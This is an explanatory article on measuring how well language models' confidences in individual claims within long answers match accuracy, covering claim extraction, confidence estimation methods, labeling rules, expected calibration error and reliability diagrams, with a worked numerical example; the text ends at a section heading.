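# Measuring the Calibration of Individual Claims in Long Model-Written Answers

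## What it means for a claim to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. Meteorologists have long checked their forecasts for it, and researchers now do the same for language models. Most of the early work looked at short answers to single questions, with one confidence for each answer. Long answers are harder to check because a few paragraphs can contain dozens of separate statements, some true and some false. Since about 2023, researchers have split long answers into single claims and tested the confidence attached to each.

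Here is an invented biography of the kind a model might write:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Henri Becquerel, and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. That year the French Academy of Sciences elected her as its first woman member. She died in Paris in 1934.

Five of the biography's seven statements are true, but the Academy voted her down in 1911, and she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. If the model gives the whole biography a confidence of 0.7, that is a fair summary, but it doesn't help a reader who has time to check only one sentence choose which one. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism using a four-claim answer with one error. Separate confidences, say 0.98 for her birthplace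 and 0.5 for the claim about the Academy, would show the reader which sentence to check, provided the numbers are reliable.

Real answers often mix correct and incorrect claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write biographies and found about 35 separate facts in each. About 40% of the sentences combined facts that Wikipedia supported with facts it didn't. Later models make fewer errors, but their answers are still mixed. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. Both models averaged more than seven correct claims per response, so most responses with a major error probably also contained several correct claims.

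### Claims, confidences and labels

A *claim* is a single checkable statement taken from a longer answer. One sentence can yield many. Min and colleagues list eight claims from a sentence about the television work of the performer Ylona Garcia. Wikipedia supported four, including her appearance in the show *ASAP*, but did not support two about her appearing in other programmes. The annotators marked the remaining two as irrelevant because those claims stated only that the other programmes were TV shows.

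A *confidence*, written $p$, is a number from 0 to 1 attached to a claim and read as the probability that the claim is true. Some models produce these numbers themselves. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims with a confidence beside each. In their illustration, the model marks a date in a biography as unverified and gives that claim a confidence of 0.3.

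A claim's *label*, written $y$, is 1 if the claim is judged true and 0 if it is judged false. The *judge* that assigns the label may be a person or a program, and is often a second language model given retrieved documents. Because there are only two labels, a tester has to either drop claims like the irrelevant ones above or decide which label they get. The *base rate* is the share of all claims in the test that are true.

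With these terms the definition is short. A model is *calibrated* if, among the claims that carry confidence $p$, a share $p$ is true. Written as a condition on every confidence value $v$ that the model uses:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = v) = v$$

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) illustrates calibration with weather forecasts. Of the days on which a calibrated forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain, about 30% should have been rainy. Abbasli and colleagues say that a reader who accepts a claim with a calibrated confidence of 0.85 should likewise expect about a 15% risk of error. That risk is the error rate across all claims with a confidence of 0.85, which the reader applies to the one claim at hand.

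### Why one claim is not enough

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.75 to the claim that Curie died in Paris, which is false. This does not show that the model is miscalibrated, since a quarter of the claims at 0.75 should be false. Had the claim been true, that would not have shown that the model is calibrated either, because a single claim's label is 0 or 1 and cannot equal 0.75. A single claim can violate calibration only if it is false at a confidence of exactly 1 or true at a confidence of exactly 0.

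The forecasting literature gives little support for the idea that each claim has its own correct probability that a better test could find. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that, when exact cases do not recur and each has only one outcome, no test on a finite data set can verify that a forecaster is right case by case if it always gives the same forecast for the same input. Forecasters that add randomness to their numbers can sometimes meet this standard, but according to *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020), meeting it then no longer means that the probabilities are correct.

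Dawid reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. He tests forecasts against outcomes without needing "true probabilities". Even under his strictest version of calibration, a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of cases and still pass in the long run, so no single case has a definitive probability. He also argues that probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense even in a fully determined world, because they are relative to the forecaster's information. This applies to claims about the past, such as where Curie died. The fact is settled, but a model's confidence of 0.5 in such a claim reflects the information the model has about it.

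Disagreements between models can be tested only over many claims. If one model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, knowing whether the claim is true does not show which probability was better founded. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that the two cannot both be right, and that enough cases of the same disagreement will reveal an error in at least one of the models. For example, if the models give 0.9 and 0.6 to each of 1,000 claims and about 900 are true, the model that gave 0.6 is miscalibrated on those claims. If about 750 are true, both models are.

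Whether a model's confidence is calibrated depends on which claims are grouped together. Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where wet and dry days strictly alternate. The forecasts are calibrated over a year, but on the odd days alone they are off by 50 percentage points. The same could happen with biographies. Min and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT's facts supported by Wikipedia fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. A model that gave the same middling confidence to claims about well-known and obscure people could be calibrated on the mixture but badly miscalibrated on each group.

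### The four steps of a measurement

Every test of claim calibration has four steps. The tester splits the answers into claims, assigns a confidence to each claim, labels each claim, and scores how well the confidences agree with the labels. In an early version of this procedure, Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, used GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and match each one to the words it came from. The confidence in a claim was the average probability that the tested model gave those words. GPT-4 then decided whether passages from Wikipedia supported the claim. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, sort a large family of newer methods by similar stages, but their final stage combines the claim scores into a confidence for the whole answer.

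Each step leaves room for choice, and the choice can move the result while the tested model stays exactly the same.

An answer can be split into claims in more than one correct way. Min and colleagues gave human experts a machine-made list of claims to revise, and the experts split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. A sentence that cites a paper makes at least two claims, that the paper exists and that it supports what the sentence says. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, answered research questions with web search. The model was wrong about the source's existence 7% of the time and about its content 29.5% of the time. A tester who treats the sentence as one claim can't measure these two error rates separately.

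How the confidences are obtained can matter even more. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) formally defines calibration for both claims and whole answers, and compares five ways of getting a confidence for each claim in biographies written by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Some methods ask the model about the claim, while others generate more answers and count how many agree with it. Depending on the method, the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and the share of claims that are true, ranged from 10.0% to 37.4%. The statement "Llama 3 8B is badly calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain the confidences.

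Labels depend on the judge and the evidence the judge consults. Min and colleagues counted a fact as supported only if English Wikipedia backed it. When they searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people, they found support for three. Their human annotators also disagreed on 4% to 12% of labels, depending on which model wrote the text.

Even with everything else fixed, the choice of score can change which method looks best. Abbasli and colleagues compared several methods on trivia questions with the model Llama 3.1 8B. A method that only rescales the model's probabilities had the lowest calibration error, 0.013. A claim-checking method called HalluMeasure had an error of 0.242 but did best when the task was to keep the most confident outputs and discard the rest.

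### A running example

All the calculations below use the following invented data. A model has written 10 answers, and a tester has split each into 10 claims. The model uses only three confidence values.

| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| All claims | 100 | 72 | 0.72 |

The base rate is 0.72. The mean confidence is (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.81. A calibrated model with these confidences would have had about 81 true claims, and this one had 72. It is overconfident at every level, by 0.11 at 0.95, 0.05 at 0.75 and 0.10 at 0.55.

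Some of that could be luck. If each claim at 0.95 had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, 42 or fewer true claims out of 50 would occur about three times in a thousand. At 0.75, 21 or fewer out of 30 would occur about one time in three, and at 0.55, 9 or fewer out of 20 would occur about one time in four. So there is good evidence of overconfidence at 0.95 but not much at the other two levels. Even the evidence at 0.95 is somewhat weaker than this calculation suggests, because errors in a long answer tend to cluster. For example, a model that has confused two people with the same name will get several facts wrong at once.

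### Accuracy and honesty about doubt

Accuracy here is the base rate, the share of claims that are true, which is 72 out of 100. Calibration can improve while accuracy stays the same. If the three confidences in the table were changed to 0.84, 0.70 and 0.45, the model would be perfectly calibrated on these claims, even though its answers were unchanged. Post-hoc calibration methods do roughly this, except that they fit the correction on one set of claims and apply it to another. Giving every claim a confidence of 0.72 would also be perfectly calibrated, but the reader could not tell which claims were more likely to be true, as with the single number for the Curie biography. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same kind of example, a model that answers everything with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Such a model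 lacks resolution, which is a difference in the share of true claims between confidence levels.

Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. On biographies, Liu and Wang's full training method raised the share of true claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but it also raised the expected calibration error from 0.124 to 0.189. On FactBench, another of their benchmarks, the calibration error fell. A reader who wants fewer false claims would still prefer the trained model's biographies, but should trust its confidences less.

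Calibration is easily confused with faithfulness, which is how well a model's wording matches its own internal certainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, give the example of an answer that states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "I'm not sure". To measure faithfulness, they first estimate each assertion's decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. They then ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of answers that do not contradict the assertion as the model's internal confidence in it. The answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between these two numbers across its assertions. If all 20 answers give 1961, the hedge is unfaithful, even though the date is correct.

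That procedure doesn't involve checking when Obama was born. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) likewise distinguishes faithfulness, which compares a model's words with its internal confidence, from calibration in the usual sense, which compares confidence with an outside judgement of the facts. Unlike calibration, faithfulness also applies to a single answer. If a model says without hedging that Curie died in Paris, and does so in 19 of 20 repeated answers, it is almost perfectly faithful on that claim. In a calibration test, the same claim is recorded with a confidence of 0.95 and a label of 0 because it is false.

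## From a long answer to claims with confidences and labels

Most models write ordinary paragraphs, so a tester has to build the list of claims, confidences and labels. Later researchers kept much of the outline of Liu and colleagues' procedure but changed how they obtain the confidences.

### The LitCab protocol

First, GPT-3.5 breaks the paragraph into independent facts. It should split the last sentence of the Curie biography, "She died in Paris in 1934", into the claims that Marie Curie died in Paris and that she died in 1934.

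In the second step, GPT-3.5 receives the paragraph again with one claim and returns the shortest segment that expresses that claim. Because GPT-3.5 sometimes rephrases the segment instead of copying it, Liu and colleagues then select the sentence in the paragraph that shares the longest string with the reply.

The third step turns those words into a confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each token as it goes. If the matched span has $L$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_L$, the claim's confidence is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

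$$p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)^{1/L}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and everything the model wrote before token $t$. Taking the $L$-th root corrects for length, because a plain product would shrink with every extra token and make claims look doubtful just because they are long.

Suppose the span is "born in Warsaw in 1867", each word is one token, and the model gave the five words probabilities of 0.90, 0.98, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.60. The product is 0.43, and the confidence is its fifth root, 0.84. If the model had given "1867" a probability of only 0.10, the product would fall to 0.07, but the confidence would fall only to 0.59. The other four words keep the average high, even though a claim about her year of birth depends almost entirely on "1867".

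In the last step, GPT-4 checks each claim against Wikipedia passages. Supported claims get the label 1 and all others get 0.

Liu and colleagues used the procedure in CaT, a benchmark of eight text-generation tasks. Five call for a phrase or a sentence, and the other three call for answers with several claims. BioGen asks for biographies of 183 people, and WikiGen for encyclopedia-style paragraphs on 100 subjects, including events and objects. QAMPARI has 1,000 questions that each need a list of answers, such as the characters who first appeared in the video game *Mega Man X*. For QAMPARI, the testers compared the claims with a reference list instead of searching Wikipedia.

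The models are now long out of date, but the results show how much the task matters. These are the expected calibration errors on the two tasks that involve writing paragraphs:

| Model | BioGen | WikiGen |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.143 | 0.102 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.105 | 0.165 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.169 | 0.045 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.114 | 0.048 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.229 | 0.168 |

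Larger LLaMA models were better calibrated on biographies and worse on WikiGen. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA 13B further trained on users' conversations, was less well calibrated than the original on both.

Liu and colleagues evaluated LitCab this way. LitCab corrects the model's token probabilities with a small extra layer trained on correct and incorrect claims. On Llama 2 7B, it cut the calibration error from 0.290 to 0.096 on QAMPARI, but only from 0.169 to 0.166 on BioGen. One plausible reason is that a QAMPARI claim is little more than a name, whereas a sentence in a biography contains many words that don't affect whether the claim is true.

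### When the confidence belongs to something else

Token probabilities apply to the words the model wrote, which can differ in several ways from the claim that the judge read and labeled.

Several claims can share a span. If the second step selects the whole sentence "She died in Paris in 1934", the claim about Paris and the claim about 1934 get the same confidence, although the first is false and the second is true. The model could still be calibrated on such pairs, since a confidence of 0.5 for both would match the share that is true, but the reader would not know which claim to check. Matching claims to single words reduces the overlap but does not remove it, because "died" belongs to both claims.

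Rewriting can also change what a claim says. The tested model wrote "She", and GPT-3.5 turned this into "Marie Curie died in Paris". If the extracting model attaches the pronoun to the wrong person, or leaves out a word such as "reportedly", the judge labels a statement that the tested model never made. Some tests also combine claims from several answers. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) merged the claims from five answers to the same prompt, so a user who saw one of those answers would not have seen all the claims in the test.

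Even when the words match the claim exactly, their token probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues point out in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that a word can have a low probability because the model is unsure of the fact, because it could have used a synonym, or because it could have moved on to a different fact. Only the first reason bears on whether the claim is true.

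Their method, claim-conditioned probability, tries to isolate that doubt. For each word, it takes the most probable alternatives and compares each one with the original using a natural language inference (NLI) model, a program that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for the word is

$$\frac{\text{probability of the alternatives that entail the original}}{\text{probability of the alternatives that entail or contradict it}}$$

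where the original word counts among the alternatives that entail it. Suppose that after "She died in" the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30, "Savoy" 0.20 and "1934" 0.50. The raw probability of "Paris" is 0.30. But "1934" would have begun a different claim, so the method leaves it out, and the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. Common function words such as "in" automatically get a score of 1, and the claim's confidence is the product of the scores of its words.

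In biographies by seven models in four languages, this score picked out false claims better than the alternatives that Fadeeva and colleagues tried. In a biography of Madonna, for example, the plain product of token probabilities flagged a correct claim, while the new score flagged a wrong number of Grammy Awards. This is evidence that the score separates true claims from false ones, but not that 60% of the claims with a score of 0.60 are true. The score also still tends to fall as claims get longer, because it is a product.

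### Agreement between repeated answers

Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. A tester can instead give the model the same prompt $k$ more times and count how many of the new answers, $r_1$ to $r_k$, support the claim $c$:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of answers } r_i \text{ that entail } c}{k}$$

Using the share of $k$ answers that support a claim as its confidence works on the claim as the extracting model wrote it, so the tester doesn't need to find a span. But it allows only $k + 1$ different confidences. With five answers these are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so a claim whose confidence should be 0.9 has to get 0.8 or 1. If the answer that contained the claim is among the five, as in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the lowest possible confidence is 0.2, because that answer supports the claim, provided the entailment check works. Good calibration at 0.2 would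 then require one in five of the claims that appear only once to be true.

Agreement also measures how often the model mentions something, which differs from how likely it is to be right. Suppose four of ten answers say that Curie shared her 1903 prize with Becquerel, one names somebody else, and five don't discuss who shared it. The claim scores 0.4 if we count the answers that support it, and 0.9 if we count those that don't contradict it. Bouchard and colleagues compared both rules and several others. Instead of counting yes or no, they averaged the probabilities from an NLI model, which also allows scores between the steps that counting produces. Checking each claim directly against the full text of the other answers and scoring by entailment did as well as or better than their more complicated methods.

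No rule for counting agreement between samples can catch a mistake that the model repeats every time. Abbasli and colleagues combined agreement with the model's checks of its own claims, then rescaled the results to fit known labels. Their claim-level method reduced calibration error on factual questions but failed on some questions built around a false premise. A model that accepts the premise can give the same wrong answer in every sample, which makes agreement high.

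### Asking the model for a probability or a number

A tester can also show the model a claim, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the answer "True", often written P(True), as the confidence. P(True) can take almost any value between 0 and 1, so few claims may have exactly the same confidence. The tester therefore has to group claims with similar confidences before comparing those confidences with the fraction of claims that are true. When token probabilities were unavailable, Jiang and colleagues estimated P(True) by asking the model repeatedly and counting how often it answered "True", which again limits the possible values.

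The simplest way to get a confidence for each claim is to ask the model for a number. Models, like people, tend to give round numbers. One sample biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, written by a model trained to express doubt, uses only 50%, 75% and 90%. The 100-claim running example also has only three confidence values. This clustering makes it easy to compute the share of claims that are true at each value, but the result then depends on a few large groups, and the test doesn't measure calibration at the values in between.

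When the tester asks also matters. Jiang and colleagues collected numbers in two ways, once while the model was listing the claims and once afterwards. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a random true claim has a higher confidence than a random false one, for which guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for claims about 100 subjects from the FActScore data:

| Source of the confidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
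|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated while listing claims | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Number stated afterwards | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.675 |
| P(True) | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.580 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| Agreement plus number stated afterwards | 0.870 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The confidences that the models stated while listing claims were barely better than guessing. Agreement beat every other single source of confidence, and adding the stated confidence to it helped, probably by breaking ties between claims with the same agreement. Both numbers are between 0 and 1, so their sum can be as high as 2. The sum can rank claims, but it needs rescaling before anyone can read it as a probability.

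These results are for models with no special training in stating confidence. *LoVeC* (2025) and Liu and Wang instead train models to give confidences for the claims in long answers. The table ranks the methods by how well they separate true claims from false ones, not by calibration error.

### Turning words into numbers

Models, like people, usually express doubt in words. To test a phrase such as "probably" for calibration, someone must first decide what probability it stands for. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* for paragraphs that mix phrases with percentages.

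"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts, so the measurement depends on the reader as well as the text. The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to hedge. They sampled eight answers to each question, had another model, Claude, summarise them in one paragraph with hedges that reflected how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to write such paragraphs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Llama when a reader who relied on its paragraph would give a high probability to the right answer to a related question.

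Their claim-level test used biographies of 500 people, a task not used in training. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also assigned each claim a confidence, copying the percentage if the text gave one. To convert phrases into numbers, it received a list of ten phrases with values from a 1990 study of how people interpret them. "Almost certain" stood for 0.95, "likely" and "probable" for 0.75, "good chance" for 0.65, "possible" for 0.3 and "unlikely" for 0.15. The trained model often wrote "I believe" or "I am confident", which are not on the list, so Claude 2 had to work out their values.

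A calibration score for verbal confidence always depends on who interprets the words. Suppose a model calls 40 claims "probable" and 26 of them are true, a share of 0.65. The model is overconfident by 0.10 if "probable" means 0.75, as in the list, but perfectly calibrated for a reader who takes it to mean 0.65.

Band and colleagues measured how closely readers agree on the confidences they assign when reading paragraphs about trivia questions. For the fully trained model, the correlation was 0.886 between two people but only 0.626 between people and Claude 2. For a model that did not hedge, the correlation between people and Claude 2 was 0.993, so most of their disagreement comes from interpreting the hedges.

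For models that state everything without hedging, Band and colleagues gave every claim a confidence of 1. The expected calibration error is then the share of false claims, or 1 minus accuracy. If the model in the running example had stated all 100 claims without hedging, its error would be 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

This rule affects how the biography results should be read:

| Model | Share true | ECE | 1 minus share true |
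|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained for accuracy only | 0.399 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to hedge | 0.468 | 0.266 | 0.532 |
| GPT-4 | 0.718 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked to state its uncertainty | 0.760 | 0.210 | 0.240 |

The trained Llama's hedges halved its calibration error compared with stating the same claims flatly. Asking GPT-4 to state its uncertainty lowered its error from 0.282 to 0.210, but more than half of that improvement came from fewer false claims. The trained Llama had a slightly lower error than plain GPT-4, even though more than half of the Llama's claims were false.

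### Turning claims into questions

Many methods estimate a model's confidence in a short answer to a single question. Most need both the question and the answer, but a claim taken from a biography comes with only a broad request such as "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue". In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing a specific question for each claim would let these methods work on long answers.

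The paper compares three approaches. The naive one pairs the claim with the original request. In question generation, the model writes a question that the claim would answer, such as "Who has written the novel 1984?", and the method scores the claim as the answer to it. The third approach also has the model answer that question. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the method scores the new answer. If it disagrees, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

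Bakman and colleagues tested 19 methods, including token probabilities, agreement between answers, P(True) and stated confidence numbers. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini each answered 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions on other topics. GPT-4o-mini split the answers into claims in two rounds, because claims from the first round often still contained more than one fact. This gave 3,544 claims from Llama and 2,339 from GPT-4o-mini. The labels came from Google searches and a judging model. The researchers tried both one question and five questions per claim.

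They scored the methods by how well discarding the most uncertain claims removes the false ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Having the model answer the new questions generally worked best, and the naive approach worked worst. Using five questions and averaging the results nearly always beat using one. The methods still scored lower than they did on short trivia questions, where the best scored 0.78 with Llama and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini.

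The sample questions that Bakman and colleagues gave the models to imitate show some of the difficulty. For the claim that Abraham Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War, the sample question asks for his most significant historical contribution. A model could reasonably answer that he ended slavery, which would not match the claim, so a true claim would get the highest uncertainty. Another sample question asks whether stock market speculation contributed to the Great Depression, which reveals the claim and leaves the model only to answer yes or no. Averaging over five questions reduces the effect of one bad question.

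Bouchard and colleagues also tested question-based methods, and checking a claim directly against other full answers did at least as well. The two studies are compatible, because the naive approach that did worse in the first did not include this direct check. A tester who can generate repeated long answers may not need the questions.

The 0-to-1 scale used by Bakman and colleagues does not measure calibration, and neither do the uncertainty values behind it. Several of the 19 methods produce entropies or other quantities that are not probabilities. To test their calibration, one must first convert these quantities to probabilities using claims with known labels, so the result depends on both the method and the conversion.

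### Supported, contradicted or not verifiable

Evidence may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. A test with only two labels therefore needs a rule for claims that the judge cannot verify.

Liu and colleagues counted every unsupported claim as false, and so did Bakman and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had their judge sort claims into true, false and subjective, and left out the subjective ones. Leaving these out prevents a model from getting credit for some very confident claims that hardly anyone could disprove. For example, in the biography of Rory Byrne, the model that Band and colleagues trained wrote that it was "certain" of his profound impact on Formula One cars, which a lenient judge would call true.

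But a claim can be factual and still be impossible to verify from the judge's sources. For example, a minor politician's birthplace may not be on Wikipedia. To limit such cases, Jiang and colleagues excluded subjects with no Wikipedia page or a page under 1,500 characters, since a short page is more likely to omit true facts. This filter narrows the test and probably raises the base rate of true claims, because short pages often belong to little-known subjects, and Min and colleagues found that models make far more errors about little-known people.

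The running example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose that 10 of its 28 claims with the label 0 were unverifiable and that the judge counted them as false:

| Confidence | Supported | Contradicted | Not verifiable | Share true if unverifiable claims count as false | Share true if the tester drops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 42 | 4 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
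| 0.55 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| All claims | 72 | 18 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Dropping the ten claims raises the base rate from 0.72 to 0.80, but the mean confidence only from 0.81 to 0.82. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, so an overconfident model looks almost calibrated.

Counting unverifiable claims as false assumes that none of them are true. Dropping them, and then applying the result to all the model's claims, assumes that they are true as often as verifiable claims with the same confidence. A tester can avoid both assumptions by calculating the share of true claims twice, first with every unverifiable claim counted as false and then with every one counted as true. Counting all ten as true raises the base rate from 0.72 to 0.82, so the real figure lies in that range. At a confidence of 0.95, the share true lies between 0.84 and 0.92, so the model is overconfident at that level however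 many of the four unverifiable claims are true. The share lies between 0.70 and 0.77 at a confidence of 0.75, and between 0.45 and 0.65 at 0.55, so the apparent overconfidence at those two levels could come entirely from counting unverifiable claims as false.

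## Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams

Once every claim has a confidence and a label, the tester can calculate how far the confidences are from the shares that are true. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = E\big[\,|E[y \mid p] - p|\,\big]$$

The inner expectation, $E[y \mid p]$, is the fraction of true claims among all those the model would give confidence $p$. The outer expectation averages the distances over the model's claims, so frequently used confidences count for more than rare ones. A calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

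This formula assumes an unlimited supply of claims, and a tester has only a sample, in which many confidences may occur only once. Testers therefore put claims with similar confidences into groups called bins. With $B$ bins, $n_b$ claims in bin $b$ and $N$ claims in all, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\big|$$

where $\bar{y}_b$ is the share true in the bin and $\bar{p}_b$ is the mean confidence. A published "ECE" is nearly always this binned estimate. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, prefer to call it the "estimated calibration error", to keep it apart from the quantity it estimates.

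Expected calibration error became popular through image classifiers, which choose among many categories. For these classifiers, it usually covers only the category with the highest probability, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) criticises it for ignoring the rest. Claims avoid this problem because a claim is either true or false, and the probability that it is true also determines the probability that it is false.

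In the running example there are only three confidences, and each can have its own bin:

| Confidence | Share of all claims | Share true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| All claims | 1.00 | 0.72 | | 0.090 |

The ECE is 0.09. The gaps at 0.95 and 0.55 are almost the same size, but the first contributes nearly three times as much because it covers more claims. The ECE equals the mean confidence minus the base rate (0.81 − 0.72) only because the model is overconfident at every level. If it were overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, the ECE would be larger than the difference between the two averages. The ECE has no sign, so a model underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.09.

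### Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident or underconfident. It plots one marker per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that are true on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A diagonal line represents perfect calibration. The model is overconfident in bins whose markers fall below the diagonal, where the share true is lower than the confidence, and underconfident in bins whose markers fall above it. A bin's gap is the vertical distance from its marker to the diagonal, and the ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin.

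All three markers for the running example lie below the diagonal, at (0.55, 0.45), (0.75, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.84). In another common pattern, the markers lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, which means the model's confidences are too extreme. Its low-confidence claims are true more often than its confidences indicate, and its high-confidence claims are true less often.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each marker horizontally at its bin's mean confidence, because the bin's centre can mislead when the claims are not spread evenly through it. For example, if every claim in a bin from 0.9 to 1 has a confidence of 0.99 and 96% are true, the model is overconfident by 0.03. A marker at the bin's centre, 0.95, would lie just above the diagonal and suggest slight underconfidence.

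Bar charts have a related problem, since the top of a bar is flat and the diagonal is not. In an example by Kängsepp and colleagues, the bar for confidences below 0.1 has a height of 0.08. The bar looks the same whether the mean confidence in the bin is 0.02, which makes the gap 0.06, or 0.08, which makes it zero. They suggest slanting the top of each bar parallel to the diagonal, so that the vertical distance between the two equals the gap everywhere in the bin.

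A reader also needs to know how many claims are behind each marker. The traditional way to show this is a small histogram under the diagram. Error bars help too, and there are two kinds. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, distinguish confidence bands, which surround the estimated shares, from consistency bands, which surround the diagonal and show how far a calibrated model's results would stray from it by chance. For the running example, 95% ranges of each kind are:

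| Confidence | Claims | Share true | Plausible range for the real share | Range expected from a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.84 | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.66 | 0.35 to 0.75 |

As before, only the gap at 0.95 is too large to be easily explained by chance. Both columns are calculated as if the claims were independent, so the real ranges are somewhat wider.

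### Opposite errors in one bin

Binning can make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. Nixon and colleagues give an extreme case with 1,000 predictions. The model gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52, and all are wrong. It gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58, and all are right. With ten bins of equal width, every prediction falls in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The mean confidence is 0.553 and the share correct is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003.

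With a separate bin for each confidence, the gaps are 0.52 and 0.42, and the ECE is 0.465. In the single bin, these errors cancel because the model is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error. They also show that for any choice of bins and any model whose confidences vary continuously, some pattern of labels gives a binned error of 0 when the true error is at least 0.49.

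The effect is milder in real data. Kumar and colleagues measured the calibration error of a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 images from the ImageNet benchmark. With the usual 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. They used the root-mean-square gap, but report the same pattern for ECE.

In the running example, the choice of bins doesn't change the expected calibration error, because there is no underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence. Putting all 100 claims into one bin still gives 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09. In other cases, overconfidence and underconfidence can occur at the same confidence level, as they can with claims about well-known and obscure people, and narrower bins can't separate them.

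### Gaps that come from chance

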